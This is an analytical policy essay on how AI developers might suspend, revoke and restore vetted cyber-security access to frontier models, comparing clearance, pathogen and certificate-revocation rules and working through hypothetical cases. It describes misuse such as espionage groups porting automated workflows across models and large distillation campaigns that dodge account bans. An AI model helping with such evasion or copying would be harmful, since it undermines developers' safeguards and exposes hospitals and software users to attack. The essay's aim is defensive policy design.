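Skills fade without practice. In a 1998 review, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of people who had stopped using a skill and found that after more than a year, their performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. It fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. But a penetration tester who loses access to one model will normally keep testing with other tools, so the skill may not fade at all.

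A model that answers questions at every step can stand in for the experienced colleague whom earlier programmes lacked, which makes written instructions more useful while the user has access. But a user who lets the model do the work may never learn the skill, and would then lose most of the ability when access ends.

There is some evidence for this second effect in medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. These doctors had also learned the task before they had AI, and a novice who had only ever worked with a model might lose more.

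Revocation works best against users who depended most on the model and worst against experts, who are likely to be the more dangerous attackers. Biology and cybersecurity also differ, because a novice in a laboratory needs practical skill as well as good advice, whereas a hacker can save much of the model's ability as a program and run it again without understanding it.

### What an AI user may keep

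A vetted cyber user's most sensitive files are probably its vulnerability findings. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, or over 200 each on average. Checking, reporting and fixing the flaws now takes longer than finding them. A partner that lost access before its flaws were fixed would still have the list.

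The user also keeps code. Much of it is harmless, such as patches and detection rules, but it can include a working exploit, which spares an attacker the work of turning a finding into an attack.

An automated workflow is a set of instructions and programs that tells a model what to do at each stage of a job. A user who loses access to one model can often connect the workflow to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage. The group's workflows rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, and people stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Closing the group's accounts cut off its access to Claude but couldn't delete instructions that the group had stored elsewhere.

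Finally, a user may keep the model's answers and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, is lawful and common when a company applies it to its own models. A competitor can also use it without permission to copy some of a model's ability, though not the model itself.

### Copying on a large scale

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Together they had generated more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and the model's answer. In September, Anthropic published much larger counts:

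| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No count given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

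These add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the counts cover different lengths of time. The counts also include uses other than copying, since Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Alibaba used it for research and development. Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

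An earlier count for Alibaba shows that the totals depend on when and how Anthropic counts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told members of Congress about 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the September count's, so the two figures can't be added.

Bans did little to stop the copying. When Anthropic closed one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Companies can also buy answers without opening an account. According to Uren, resellers who give Chinese customers cheap access to American models also sell logs of those customers' questions and the models' answers. Uren doubts that the US government can do much about such a profitable market. A vetted user who had lost access could also sell saved answers.

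This evidence bears only indirectly on vetted users, because Anthropic says that all the campaigns targeted models on general sale and that it has seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. But its research found that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities even when the answers used to train it contain little about biology or hacking, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic also says that Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber abilities because the safeguards got in the way, and switched to models it considered less protected. Vetted access removes some of those safeguards, so each answer could be more useful to someone copying the model.

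A developer needs to watch the volume and variety of a vetted user's requests while the user still has access, because by the time it revokes access, the user may already have enough answers to train a model on.

### Forty unpatched flaws

Suppose a testing firm loses access while it holds details of 40 flaws that nobody has patched. Suppose also that the flaws have a half-life of 60 days, meaning that software makers fix half of the remaining ones every 60 days. After *t* days, the number left is

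*N* = 40 × (1/2)^(*t*/60)

After 90 days, or 1.5 half-lives, about 14 flaws remain. The table shows how that number changes if patching is faster or slower.

| Half-life | Left after 30 days | Left after 90 days | Left after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 34 | 24 | 14 |
| 60 days | 28 | 14 | 5 |
| 30 days | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 15 days | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Shortening the half-life from 60 days to 30 reduces the number left after 90 days from 14 to 5. The revocation date doesn't affect this number, because the firm already has the details and can use them without the model.

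Revocation stops the firm's list of unpatched flaws from growing. If the firm kept access and found ten more flaws every 30 days, it would hold about 33 unpatched flaws after 90 days. Revocation would keep it from finding about 19 of those, but only patching can reduce the other 14.

Even a few remaining flaws can matter, because an attacker may need only one. If each flaw independently gave the firm a 5% chance of getting into a particular hospital, 40 flaws would give it an 87% chance of getting in. Patching nearly two-thirds of them, leaving 14, would lower that chance only to about 51%. With 5 left, it would still be 23%.

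The steady half-life is a simplification. Software makers tend to fix the easy flaws first, and some devices never receive updates. A patch protects only the customers who install it. Attackers can study a new patch to find the flaw it fixes and then attack everyone who hasn't updated, so the danger from a flaw may rise before it falls.

Revocation can also slow patching. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use the model to write patches. If the firm had been helping software makers fix flaws and its removal doubled the half-life to 120 days, 24 flaws would remain after 90 days instead of 14. A firm that loses access for an innocent reason should be able to finish reporting its findings. If the developer suspects the firm, the developer should take over the reporting.

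### Limiting what remains

A developer can limit what a user keeps by releasing sensitive results in stages. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published only a cryptographic hash for many of the unpatched flaws it had found. A hash is a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the patch is out, Anthropic can publish the description and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

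A developer could treat a vetted user's findings in a similar way. If the user's work turned up 40 flaws in other companies' software, the developer might release full details of ten, then wait for the fixes before releasing ten more. If it then revoked access, the user would have details of ten unpatched flaws from that work instead of 40. The developer could verify this from its own records, although a skilled user might work out a withheld flaw from a hint. Releasing details in stages doesn't suit a company that is checking its own software, because it needs them immediately to make repairs. It also leaves the developer holding a store of undisclosed flaws that would attract thieves.

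Deletion certificates, which are signed statements that a user has destroyed its copies, are much weaker because they depend on the user's honesty. They may still prompt an honest firm to search its backups and old laptops, and a false certificate would give the developer clearer grounds to sue. For the most sensitive work, the developer could keep the files on its own servers and let the user work on them remotely. It could then confirm that the files on its servers were deleted, but it couldn't rule out that someone had photographed the screen.

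A contract can also bind users after they lose access. It could forbid them to sell exploits, share details of unpatched vulnerabilities or train another model on the restricted model's answers. The developer usually learns of a breach only when the material turns up, and it can't sue a company it knows only by a false name.

A model trained on saved answers may carry evidence of that training. Tom Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), put a hidden statistical pattern into a model's text and looked for traces of it in models trained on that text. When they could examine the new model directly, they detected the training with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carried the pattern. A developer would have to add the pattern before the user saved the answers, and rewriting the answers might weaken it.

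Warnings to software makers are the best of these measures for unpatched flaws. They work without the former user's cooperation, the software maker can confirm that it received them, and a tester can check whether the patch works. The AI developer must have records of what the user found, or get them from the user. It should start with flaws for which the user has a working exploit, and tell the software maker that someone outside may already have the details. It doesn't need to name the user or accuse anyone. If a flaw is in a client's private system, the warning should go to that client, who may never have heard from the AI developer, only from the testing firm.

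## Appeals, mistakes and restoring access

A user who loses access may believe that the company made a mistake, or may have since fixed a real fault. An appeal is a review of the original decision, while a new application is judged on whether the user qualifies today. A firm wrongly accused of an attack needs an appeal, because a new application could restore its access but leave the accusation on file.

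### One contested clearance

Suppose officials plan to revoke the clearance of an engineer at a defence contractor because she fell $38,000 behind on her credit cards after a divorce. They must normally send her a statement of reasons first. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) describes this as a formal notice that explains why the government plans to revoke a clearance and lets the holder reply with evidence. Hers might list each unpaid account.

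Under the Defense Department's directive for contractors, a person facing allegations has 20 days to answer in writing, under oath, and must admit or deny each one. They can ask for a hearing or let a judge decide from written submissions. If they don't ask for a hearing, the government sends them its file and gives them 30 days to respond.

At a hearing, a government lawyer has to prove any fact the clearance holder disputes. The holder then has to persuade an administrative judge that she should keep her clearance despite the facts she admitted or the lawyer proved. She can call witnesses and hire a lawyer at her own expense. If the concern is debt, a year of payments under a repayment plan would help her much more than a promise to start one.

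Either side can appeal within 15 days of the judge's decision and has 45 days from that decision to file its arguments. The other side then has 20 days to reply. The appeal board looks for errors in the judge's work and accepts no new evidence, so if the engineer pays off her last credit card after the hearing, the board won't consider it. If she loses, she can't apply again until a year after the first decision against her.

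Other agencies have their own procedures, but the 1995 executive order on clearances sets minimum requirements. If the person asks, the agency must provide the documents behind its decision, as far as national security and disclosure law allow. The final appeal normally goes to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

The engineer's own deadlines take up only a few months, but neither the judge nor the appeal board has a fixed deadline, so the government can cause most of the wait. The FBI employees who waited an average of 527 days in long suspensions had the same problem. Contractors have an advantage over AI users because the Defense Department publishes its judges' decisions with the names removed, so the engineer's lawyer can check how others with similar debts fared.

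### Why courts rarely review the merits

If the engineer loses her appeal, a court is unlikely to consider whether she deserved to lose, mainly because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine refit base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, his failure to disclose two earlier gun convictions, and past drinking problems. His job required a clearance, so he lost the job too.

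Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it had judged him correctly. Because a clearance decision predicts what someone might do, the majority thought outsiders were badly placed to decide how much risk the Navy should accept. The board would also have upheld the Navy's decision only if the evidence more likely than not supported it, whereas under the clearance rules any doubt counts against the holder.

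*Egan* concerned an administrative board and a federal employment statute, so it left room to argue about constitutional claims. According to an article in the *Stanford Law Review* symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a later appeals court ruling, known as *Lee*, closed off such claims and gave officials "near-total immunity". By the article's count, about 2.9 million people held active clearances in October 2019, and any of them could lose one.

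Courts have good reason to show restraint when an agency has investigated someone, heard their reply and reached a decision, but less reason when nobody has taken any of these steps.

### The 2025 revocations and Mark Zaid

In March 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced on social media that she had revoked the clearances of several people, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. On March 22 President Trump issued a memorandum listing people whose access to secrets was "no longer in the national interest" (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He directed every agency to revoke any clearances those people held.

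The 15 people on the list included former President Joe Biden and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). In August 2025 the Trump administration revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former national security officials. Other orders targeted the clearances of lawyers at firms Trump had criticised.

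Zaid had represented the whistleblower whose disclosures led to Trump's first impeachment, and he sued in May 2025. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* summarises the result. On December 23 Judge Amir Ali blocked the government from enforcing the memorandum against him. Ali accepted that courts can't second-guess predictions about national security, but held that they can review how the government revokes a clearance. He found that Zaid was likely to win on three constitutional grounds:

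- The government had retaliated against him for representing clients who opposed it, which violated the First Amendment.
- It had damaged his reputation and his ability to practise his profession without any process.
- It had interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

The government answers that the Constitution gives the president control over national secrets. In a May 2025 filing quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Trump effort to yank whistleblower attorney's security clearance* (2025), it called Zaid's clearance "a quintessential political question not cognizable in federal court". The argument has some force. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and a judge has no obvious standard for how much doubt a president should tolerate. A president who suspects a leak may also have to choose between revealing a source in court and leaving the suspect with access.

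But the argument has no obvious limit. In its appeal brief, the government argued that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive branch and that judges can't second-guess them, according to Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). If that applies whatever the reason for a revocation, a court would have to dismiss the case even if the president admitted retaliating.

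A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on May 14, 2026. Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said his client had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, according to Law & Crime's *A blank check for forbidden government retaliation*. Judge Neomi Rao read an earlier ruling to mean that courts cannot review the revocation decision itself. She also asked what would happen if a president first cancelled the executive orders that set out the clearance process and then made an individual decision. Any right that rests only on an executive order is vulnerable in this way, because a president can repeal the order.

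The same judges heard the government's appeals over its orders against four law firms, all of which had won in the lower courts. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reported that the judges pressed the government on the difference between "national security" and "national interest". The distinction matters because courts defer to predictions about security under *Egan*, and "national interest" could cover almost anything a president dislikes.

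Zaid got his access back in January 2026, while the appeal went on. The panel had not ruled by late July, and no decision has surfaced since. Even if he wins, he might lose access again before long. Black Enterprise noted that Ali's order lets the government seek revocation through its standard procedures, and *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that agencies might try again for new reasons. But they would have to state those reasons and let Zaid answer them.

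Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and a critic of the president, hasn't had that chance. On August 7, 2026, a Pentagon spokesman announced on social media that Kendall had lost his clearance for disclosing classified information about Air Force One. Kendall denies it. Zaid, who now represents him, told Military Times that the post was the Pentagon's only contact with them and that it didn't identify the information. Kendall can't show that the information was already public if he doesn't know which information the Pentagon means.

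Courts may be more willing to order an internal appeal than to decide the case themselves. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports a split July 2026 decision in favour of intelligence officers fired over their work on diversity programmes. The decision concerned their jobs rather than their clearances, and the government has asked the full court to review it.

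If an AI company removed a researcher for criticising it, the researcher would have less protection than Zaid. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it generally doesn't stop a private company from removing a critic. The researcher would have to rely on the contract and on whatever appeal the company offered.

### Pathogens and the Entity List

Laboratories and listed companies get a much simpler review than the engineer does.

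| Decision | Time allowed to challenge it | Who reviews it | Deadline for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's clearance | 20 days to answer, then 15 to appeal the judge's decision | A judge, then an appeal board | None fixed |
| Laboratory's pathogen registration | 30 days | The department that runs its registration | None fixed |
| Individual's access to pathogens | 180 days | The same department | None fixed |
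| Place on the Entity List | No limit | The committee that decides listings | A vote within 30 days of circulation |

A laboratory must appeal in writing and state the facts it relies on. Thirty days is often enough, because the laboratory already has its own inspection reports and a responsible official who knows the rules. An individual may need much longer. If the FBI confused a microbiologist with a convicted man of the same name, the microbiologist might have to get records from a distant court and ask the FBI to correct its file. The 180-day limit for individuals allows time for that, but the microbiologist stays out of the laboratory in the meantime.

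A company on the Entity List can petition for removal at any time by writing to the committee's chair. Under the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, the committee has 30 days to vote, starting when the chair first circulates the petition to the departments, and it can postpone the vote by unanimous agreement. A petition could therefore wait with the chair before the 30 days begin.

The reply has to state the decision and that it is final, but it doesn't have to give reasons, so a refused company may not learn whether the committee disbelieved its evidence or wanted something else. The company also can't use the ordinary appeal process for export decisions. The same committee makes the listing and hears the petition. This makes sense if the company has changed its conduct, but it is a poor way to find out whether the listing was a mistake.

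### How Fort Detrick got its registration back

The suspension at Fort Detrick shows how officials can restore access in stages after a real fault. In May 2018 a flood damaged the plant that sterilised the Army laboratory's wastewater with steam, so the laboratory switched to a chemical system. In June 2019 CDC inspectors found that the new system had mechanical problems and that staff weren't consistently following the new procedures.

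The inspectors also found failures unrelated to the flood. One worker had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without respiratory protection while colleagues worked on a dead monkey. Another had propped open a door while removing hazardous waste. The Army reported that no dangerous material had escaped from the laboratory.

The suspension stopped all work on select agents from July to November, and the work remained limited until the CDC restored full operations in late March 2020. Some projects lost more than those months, because scientists can't pause an infection in an animal or hold a sample that has to be tested on a particular day. They may have to repeat the whole experiment.

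The partial restart in November delayed full operations by another four months and lost research time, but it let the CDC see whether the repairs and retraining worked before the laboratory was busy again. An inspector can't tell from a written plan whether tired staff will follow it on a busy day. With fewer experiments under way, a second failure would also have put fewer people at risk.

### OpenAI's mistake and the routes back

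The clearest published error in an AI access programme is OpenAI's technical fault in its identity checks for individual Daybreak Blue users. The company corrected the fault and removed access from the affected accounts. It told those users, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." OpenAI did not say how many users were affected.

OpenAI invited the users who lost access through its own fault to verify their identity again and reapply, but it judges the new applications under its current requirements and doesn't guarantee that anyone will get access back. A user whom OpenAI approved before it required a hardware key could therefore have to meet a stricter test to return than they met the first time.

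OpenAI doesn't say whether the faulty identity check approved people it should have rejected. If it did, stopping access at once was reasonable, because OpenAI no longer knew who was using those accounts. But that reason stops applying once a user passes the corrected check, so OpenAI could then restore their access automatically and give them a few weeks to meet any newer requirement.

Users who fail verification have even fewer options. The system may offer another attempt, but support staff can't override a decision or grant access. This rule makes sense because a persuasive impostor could otherwise talk a support agent into an approval. But someone else who can see the evidence needs to be able to correct mistakes. An honest user whose passport the software misreads might fail every time and never reach a person who can look at it.

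Anthropic has been more open about the risk of error. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which describes the Cyber Verification Program before it had tiers, says the company expects to decline some eligible applications by mistake. Anthropic offers a form for reports and appeals, but first asks users to check that they are signed in to the approved organisation and that their work isn't something it prohibits for everyone. Those checks should settle many complaints without a reviewer.

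Anthropic's current page for the programme doesn't mention an appeal form. It says rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence or after something has changed. It doesn't say whether users Anthropic has removed for a violation can reapply on the same terms.

A seven-day wait before reapplying is much shorter than the year a contractor must wait. It suits a firm that only forgot a certificate, but it also gives an impostor up to 52 attempts a year. If each forged application had a 2% chance of success and Anthropic judged each one in isolation, the impostor would have a 65% chance of getting in within a year. Reviewers need to see earlier applications, and a user removed for serious misuse should wait longer.

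Reapplying also does little to help a firm whose original evidence was right. If a reviewer misread the firm's accreditation, sending the same document again may produce the same result. Even if the new application succeeds, Anthropic may never learn that the reviewer made a mistake.

### What the ban figures can show

Anthropic reported about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals across all its users from July to December 2025. There were about 3.6% as many appeals as bans, and about 3.3% of appeals succeeded.

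These totals cover everyone who uses Claude, including spammers and people who open accounts in bulk, so they are weak evidence about vetted security firms. A vetted firm has proved its identity and loses more when its access is withdrawn, so it would probably appeal more often and with better evidence. A ban also closes the whole account, while most vetted users who lose a tier can still use the public model.

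The totals don't show how many bans were wrong, either. If every wrongly banned user appealed and reviewers decided every appeal correctly, there were 1,700 mistakes. If 3.3% of bans were wrong, the same as the share of appeals that succeeded, there were about 47,000. The true number is probably below 47,000, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but it could be higher if reviewers often rejected valid appeals.

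A company could measure its error rate by taking a random sample of revocations, including those that nobody appealed, and having a new reviewer decide each case again from the full record. If 10 out of 200 turned out to be wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 8%. A small programme might not have 200 revocations in several years, so it could check them all.

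### What a fair appeal needs

An appeal is useful only if the notice gave the user a specific claim to answer. A firm told only that it broke the rules may send fifty documents and still leave out the one that would address the reviewer's concern.

The reviewer should have taken no part in the original decision and must have the power to reverse it. Reading the user's answer and the underlying logs before the investigator's summary also helps, because otherwise the reviewer may start from the investigator's mistaken assumption and look only for gaps in the user's defence. An AI company will probably offer just one appeal, so it should accept new evidence at that stage, even though the clearance appeal board does not.

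Once access is off, users can have a long time to submit evidence for an appeal. Giving a user 60 days to find an old contract, for example, adds no risk from the model. The company should answer quickly, because an innocent user loses another day of work for every day it takes. Two weeks would be a reasonable limit for most revocations, with a senior manager taking over any case that runs late. A firm in the middle of an emergency should get at least a temporary answer within a day.

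If the company revoked access by mistake, it should restore the same tier at once, without a new application or a trial period. It should also mark the revocation as a mistake in its records, tell anyone it had informed of the revocation, and refund the time the user paid for and couldn't use. A user firm may have to answer questions about past revocations when it applies elsewhere, so the company should give it a letter saying that this one was an error.

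Staged restoration is for users who were at fault and have fixed the problem. Officials also brought Mythos 5 back in stages, starting with a list of named organisations. Suppose a testing firm lost Red Team Access because a former employee's credentials still worked and someone used them. The firm could return to Defense Access as soon as it had replaced its credentials. It could then get Red Team Access for five testers on one approved contract, and for the rest of the team after 30 days without another unauthorised login.

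The conditions should address the original fault. Weekly reports on who still has credentials would make sense for this firm, but a ban on publishing research would not. Each condition also needs an end date, or the firm could still be filing weekly reports three years later because nobody remembered to lift the requirement.

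## A complete revocation procedure, worked through

The rules on pathogens and clearances set strict deadlines for users but few for officials, while the rules on website certificates set deadlines for whoever does the revoking. A certificate is a small file that helps a browser confirm it has reached, say, a bank's real website. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files and must revoke one quickly if, for example, someone steals the secret key that goes with it.

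### Twenty-four hours or five days

The CA/Browser Forum (2026), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, sets two main deadlines for revoking a certificate. An authority must revoke within 24 hours if it learns that someone has stolen the key or that its check of who controls the website was unreliable. It has up to five days if a customer has misused the certificate, broken the agreement or changed details that appear in the certificate. Anyone can report a problem at any hour, and within a day the authority must send its preliminary findings to the customer and the person who reported it.

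Before 2018, the 24-hour deadline applied to all 15 grounds for revocation, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018). The Forum extended the deadline for cases with no immediate threat, but certificate authorities missed the longer deadline too. In May 2024, Wilson told the Forum of "numerous incidents" of late revocation (*Revocation Timelines*, 2024). The rules allowed no exceptions, even though sudden revocation could affect banks, medical devices and air travel.

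Two months later DigiCert, a large authority, found that it had left out an underscore in one of its checks of who controlled a website. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, describes what followed. DigiCert gave customers 24 hours' notice, but some took the email for phishing and others said they never got it. One customer obtained a court order against revocation. DigiCert then allowed up to five days and tried to work out which customers had exceptional reasons for delay. The claims overwhelmed its staff, so it extended the deadline for everyone who hadn't finished. It revoked 83,267 certificates in five days instead of one.

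In 2025, a typing error in a policy document misdescribed about 75 million Microsoft certificates that were still valid. Microsoft had to revoke them within five days, although they worked as intended, and it missed the deadline. Microsoft PKI Services warned that revoking them all at once would create lists of more than 600 megabytes, too large for some software to process, and chose weekly batches. By August it had revoked about 7.6 million certificates, while nearly 37 million had expired without revocation. Another authority, SHECA, missed a deadline that October and gave itself eight more days, as wangjiatai (2025) reported in *SHECA*.

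An AI company should therefore match its deadlines to the danger and settle any exceptions before an emergency. It also needs a way to pause a tester's access while it checks, because a tester who has to reapply after revocation may wait weeks. Certificate authorities have no such step, since the Forum's rules forbid them to list a certificate as suspended, but they can revoke a doubtful certificate and issue a new one, often automatically.

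### The procedure

The table is a constructed example, not any company's policy. It assumes a cyber programme with three tiers modelled on Anthropic's: defence, testing and critical systems.

| Trigger | First step | Evidence needed | Decider | Notice | Deadline for review | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed requirement | Pause the person or workspace with the fault | Account record | Software; a reviewer if the user disputes it | Immediate, naming the fault | One day after a dispute | Automatic after repair |
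| Stolen credentials | Block the credentials | Credible report or unexplained login | Investigator on duty | With the block | 24 hours | Identity check and new credentials |
| Changed circumstances | Keep access but stop the user expanding it | Record of the change | Reviewer | 30 days, unless there is a danger | 30 days | New application or agreed safeguards |
| Suspected misuse | Suspend the account involved | Specific facts to suspend; a second, independent finding to revoke | Investigator suspends; two other people revoke | With the suspension | First findings in 24 hours, decision in 14 days | Same tier if cleared, in stages if at fault |
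| Refused check | Ask again, then lower the tier | Proof of the request and no good reason for refusing | Reviewer; two people to revoke | 14 days | 60 days | Records or an outside auditor's report |
| Unreported incident | Limit access to current work | Proof that the firm knew and stayed silent | Two reviewers | Immediate | 14 days | Inspection, then in stages |

The procedure treats a lapse as over once it is repaired, as the pathogen rules do for some faults. Under the eCFR, a laboratory that loses its responsible official can carry on if it appoints another approved person. The 24-hour limit for stolen credentials comes from the rules for certificates. Access continues after a change of circumstances. This is modeled on cleared firms, which can keep their status while they negotiate safeguards against a new foreign owner.

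For suspected misuse, the procedure requires specific facts, as the Entity List does, and separates investigators from the people who decide, as the security clearance process does. The 60-day period for a refused check matches the first step towards the Unverified List. An unreported incident leads to limits on the whole firm because Texas A&M's failure to report gave officials reason to doubt all its laboratories. Failure to report doesn't lead to revocation by itself, because the Federal Select Agent Program reserves revocation for the most serious or repeated failures. The staged return of access follows the example of Fort Detrick.

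The 14-day limit has no precedent in the older systems. It is based on the assumption that an AI company can decide faster than officials because it usually has the logs already. If the company misses the deadline, users in the defence and testing tiers automatically regain access, while critical-systems cases go to a senior manager. Users can appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision, but a revocation stays in force during the appeal, as it does for a laboratory.

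### A lost key

A malware researcher works in a hospital's security team of eight, all in the defence tier. At 9 a.m. on Monday she reports that she has lost her only hardware key.

At 9:05 the software removes the key from her account, ends her sessions and pauses her access. She receives a notice to register a new key. Her seven colleagues keep working. A job that has been sorting suspicious files since 8 a.m. also continues because it runs under the team's service account, and a colleague takes it over. If she had started it under her own login, it would have stopped and the colleague would have had to restart it. The hospital department waiting for her analysis gets it a day late.

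A new key arrives at 11 a.m. on Tuesday. The hospital's administrator confirms by video call that she is the person registering it, and the software restores her access 26 hours after her report. The incident is recorded as a lapse rather than a violation.

Leaving her access on would have saved her about a day's work, but anyone with both the key and her password could have used the account for those 26 hours. Pausing the whole team would have stopped eight times as much work and might have left the hospital without help during a break-in. Treating the loss as a violation would have put an entry on her record that she might have to explain to another company.

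### Permission that arrives late

A testing firm has 30 people in the testing tier. One of them is running an agent against a hospital group's booking system, with the group's written permission.

- **Tuesday, 2:00 p.m.** Monitoring software flags requests for an exploit against a payroll server that isn't among the agreed targets.
- **2:20 p.m.** The investigator on duty confirms the mismatch and suspends the tester's account on every route, which also stops the agent. Under the threshold formula, this takes much less certainty than revocation.
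- **2:30 p.m.** The tester and the firm's security contact receive a notice that names the server and asks for written permission to test it.
- **3:00 p.m.** A colleague takes over the authorised test and removes the accounts that the agent created on the booking system.
- **4:00 p.m.** The AI company warns the payroll server's operator, because the tester may have kept a working exploit.
- **Wednesday, 2:00 p.m.** The company sends the firm its first findings. The logs confirm the attack, and a hospital manager thinks somebody extended the test but can't find the document.
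- **Thursday, 2:00 p.m.** The written permission arrives.

A reviewer still has to check when the client signed it and whether the client had authority over the payroll server.

| What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The server's owner signed before the attack | Restore the same access at once and record that the tester did nothing wrong |
| The server's owner signed afterwards | Give a warning and let the tester work only on targets the firm has confirmed, for 30 days |
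| The signer had no authority over the server | Keep the suspension while two other people decide on revocation |

If a customer reports that nobody authorised a certificate request, the certificate authority must revoke the certificate unless the customer approves the request after the fact. An AI company should be stricter about late approval, because the tester has already attacked a working system without knowing whether the owner would agree. OpenAI treats security work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse. But the owner's later approval makes it less likely that the tester was malicious, so revocation would be excessive for a first offence.

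Suppose the owner signed on Monday and the firm forgot to update its list of targets. The tester gets access back on Thursday afternoon, having lost about two days. The other 29 testers lose no time, though the colleague has extra work, and the hospital gets its report up to two days late. If the whole firm had been suspended, its testers would have lost about 60 days of work in total.

If the tester had been an attacker whose agent sent a request every ten seconds, leaving the account on until Thursday would have allowed 17,280 more requests. Accepting a forged letter would be worse, because the attacker would return with a clean record. The reviewer should call the hospital to confirm the letter, using a phone number that didn't come from the firm.

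### A sale to an unsuitable buyer

Another testing firm has 40 people in the testing tier, and six of them also have critical-systems access. A company that trades in undisclosed software flaws wants to buy the firm. The buyer won't name its customers, so it couldn't join the programme itself.

The older systems differ on when a sale should affect access. A laboratory registered for select agents needs approval before its ownership changes. A cleared US firm must report negotiations with a foreign buyer when they begin, according to the U.S. Army's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI)*. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, the firm can then stay eligible while it negotiates safeguards in good faith, if there is no sign of danger to classified information. The Defense Department was stricter in 2014. Officials could invalidate a firm's clearance if a sale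 closed before they had finished their review, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2014).

The constructed procedure combines early reporting with continued access:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The firm reports that talks have begun. It keeps its access but can't add people or link new cloud accounts. |
| 15 | The reviewer finds that the buyer wouldn't qualify, and gives the firm the end dates for each tier. |
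| 45 | The sale closes. Six people lose critical-systems access. The rest of the testing team may only finish existing contracts. |
| 75 | The AI company either accepts the firm's safeguards or ends its remaining access. |

The firm could offer safeguards like those used at foreign-owned companies with US security clearances. In a proxy agreement, approved US citizens with no ties to the foreign owner exercise the owner's voting rights, and the company must be able to run as an independent business. The firm could similarly have independent directors control the testing team and keep the buyer's staff away from the team's accounts and findings. But the US government can inspect a cleared company and cut off its contracts, while an AI company would rely mostly on what the directors tell it. Under this procedure, the firm therefore loses critical-systems access even if it offers these safeguards.

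The revocation applies to everyone at the firm, because they all have the same new owner. Agents already running when a tier ends get 48 hours to finish, but can't take on new targets. If the firm can complete tests for only five of its eight clients by day 75, the other three will have had 60 days to find another tester. The AI company should also tell the software makers about any unpatched flaws in the firm's retained findings before day 45, when the buyer gains control of the firm's files.

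Ending access would take tools away from 40 people and might lose the firm its clients, which would be unnecessary if the safeguards would have worked. But if the safeguards would have failed, delay would help the buyer, because a team that finds two unpatched flaws a week would give the buyer eight or nine more to sell in 30 days. The grace-period calculation can balance these harms only after someone has estimated how likely the buyer is to get the findings.

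If the firm hides the sale until it closes, the case becomes an unreported incident. The firm therefore needs a precise deadline for reporting a sale. The Department of Defense (2026) has proposed a rule on ownership risks among its contractors. According to *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts*, the rule would give contractors three or ten business days to report certain changes and 90 days to put safeguards in place.

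### Measures an outsider could use

Outsiders can't see individual cases, so they have to rely largely on figures the company publishes. Those figures can easily mislead, as an example with small numbers shows.

| Measure | Example | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to suspension | Nine cases take an hour and one takes 60 days | The median is one hour, but the mean is six days |
| Time to a final decision | Eight cases close in 5 days and two are still open after 200 | Closed cases average 5 days, but all ten users have waited 44 days on average |
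| Share of suspensions lifted | The company lifts 45 of 50 | The 90% could reflect careless suspensions or quick checks that cleared innocent people |
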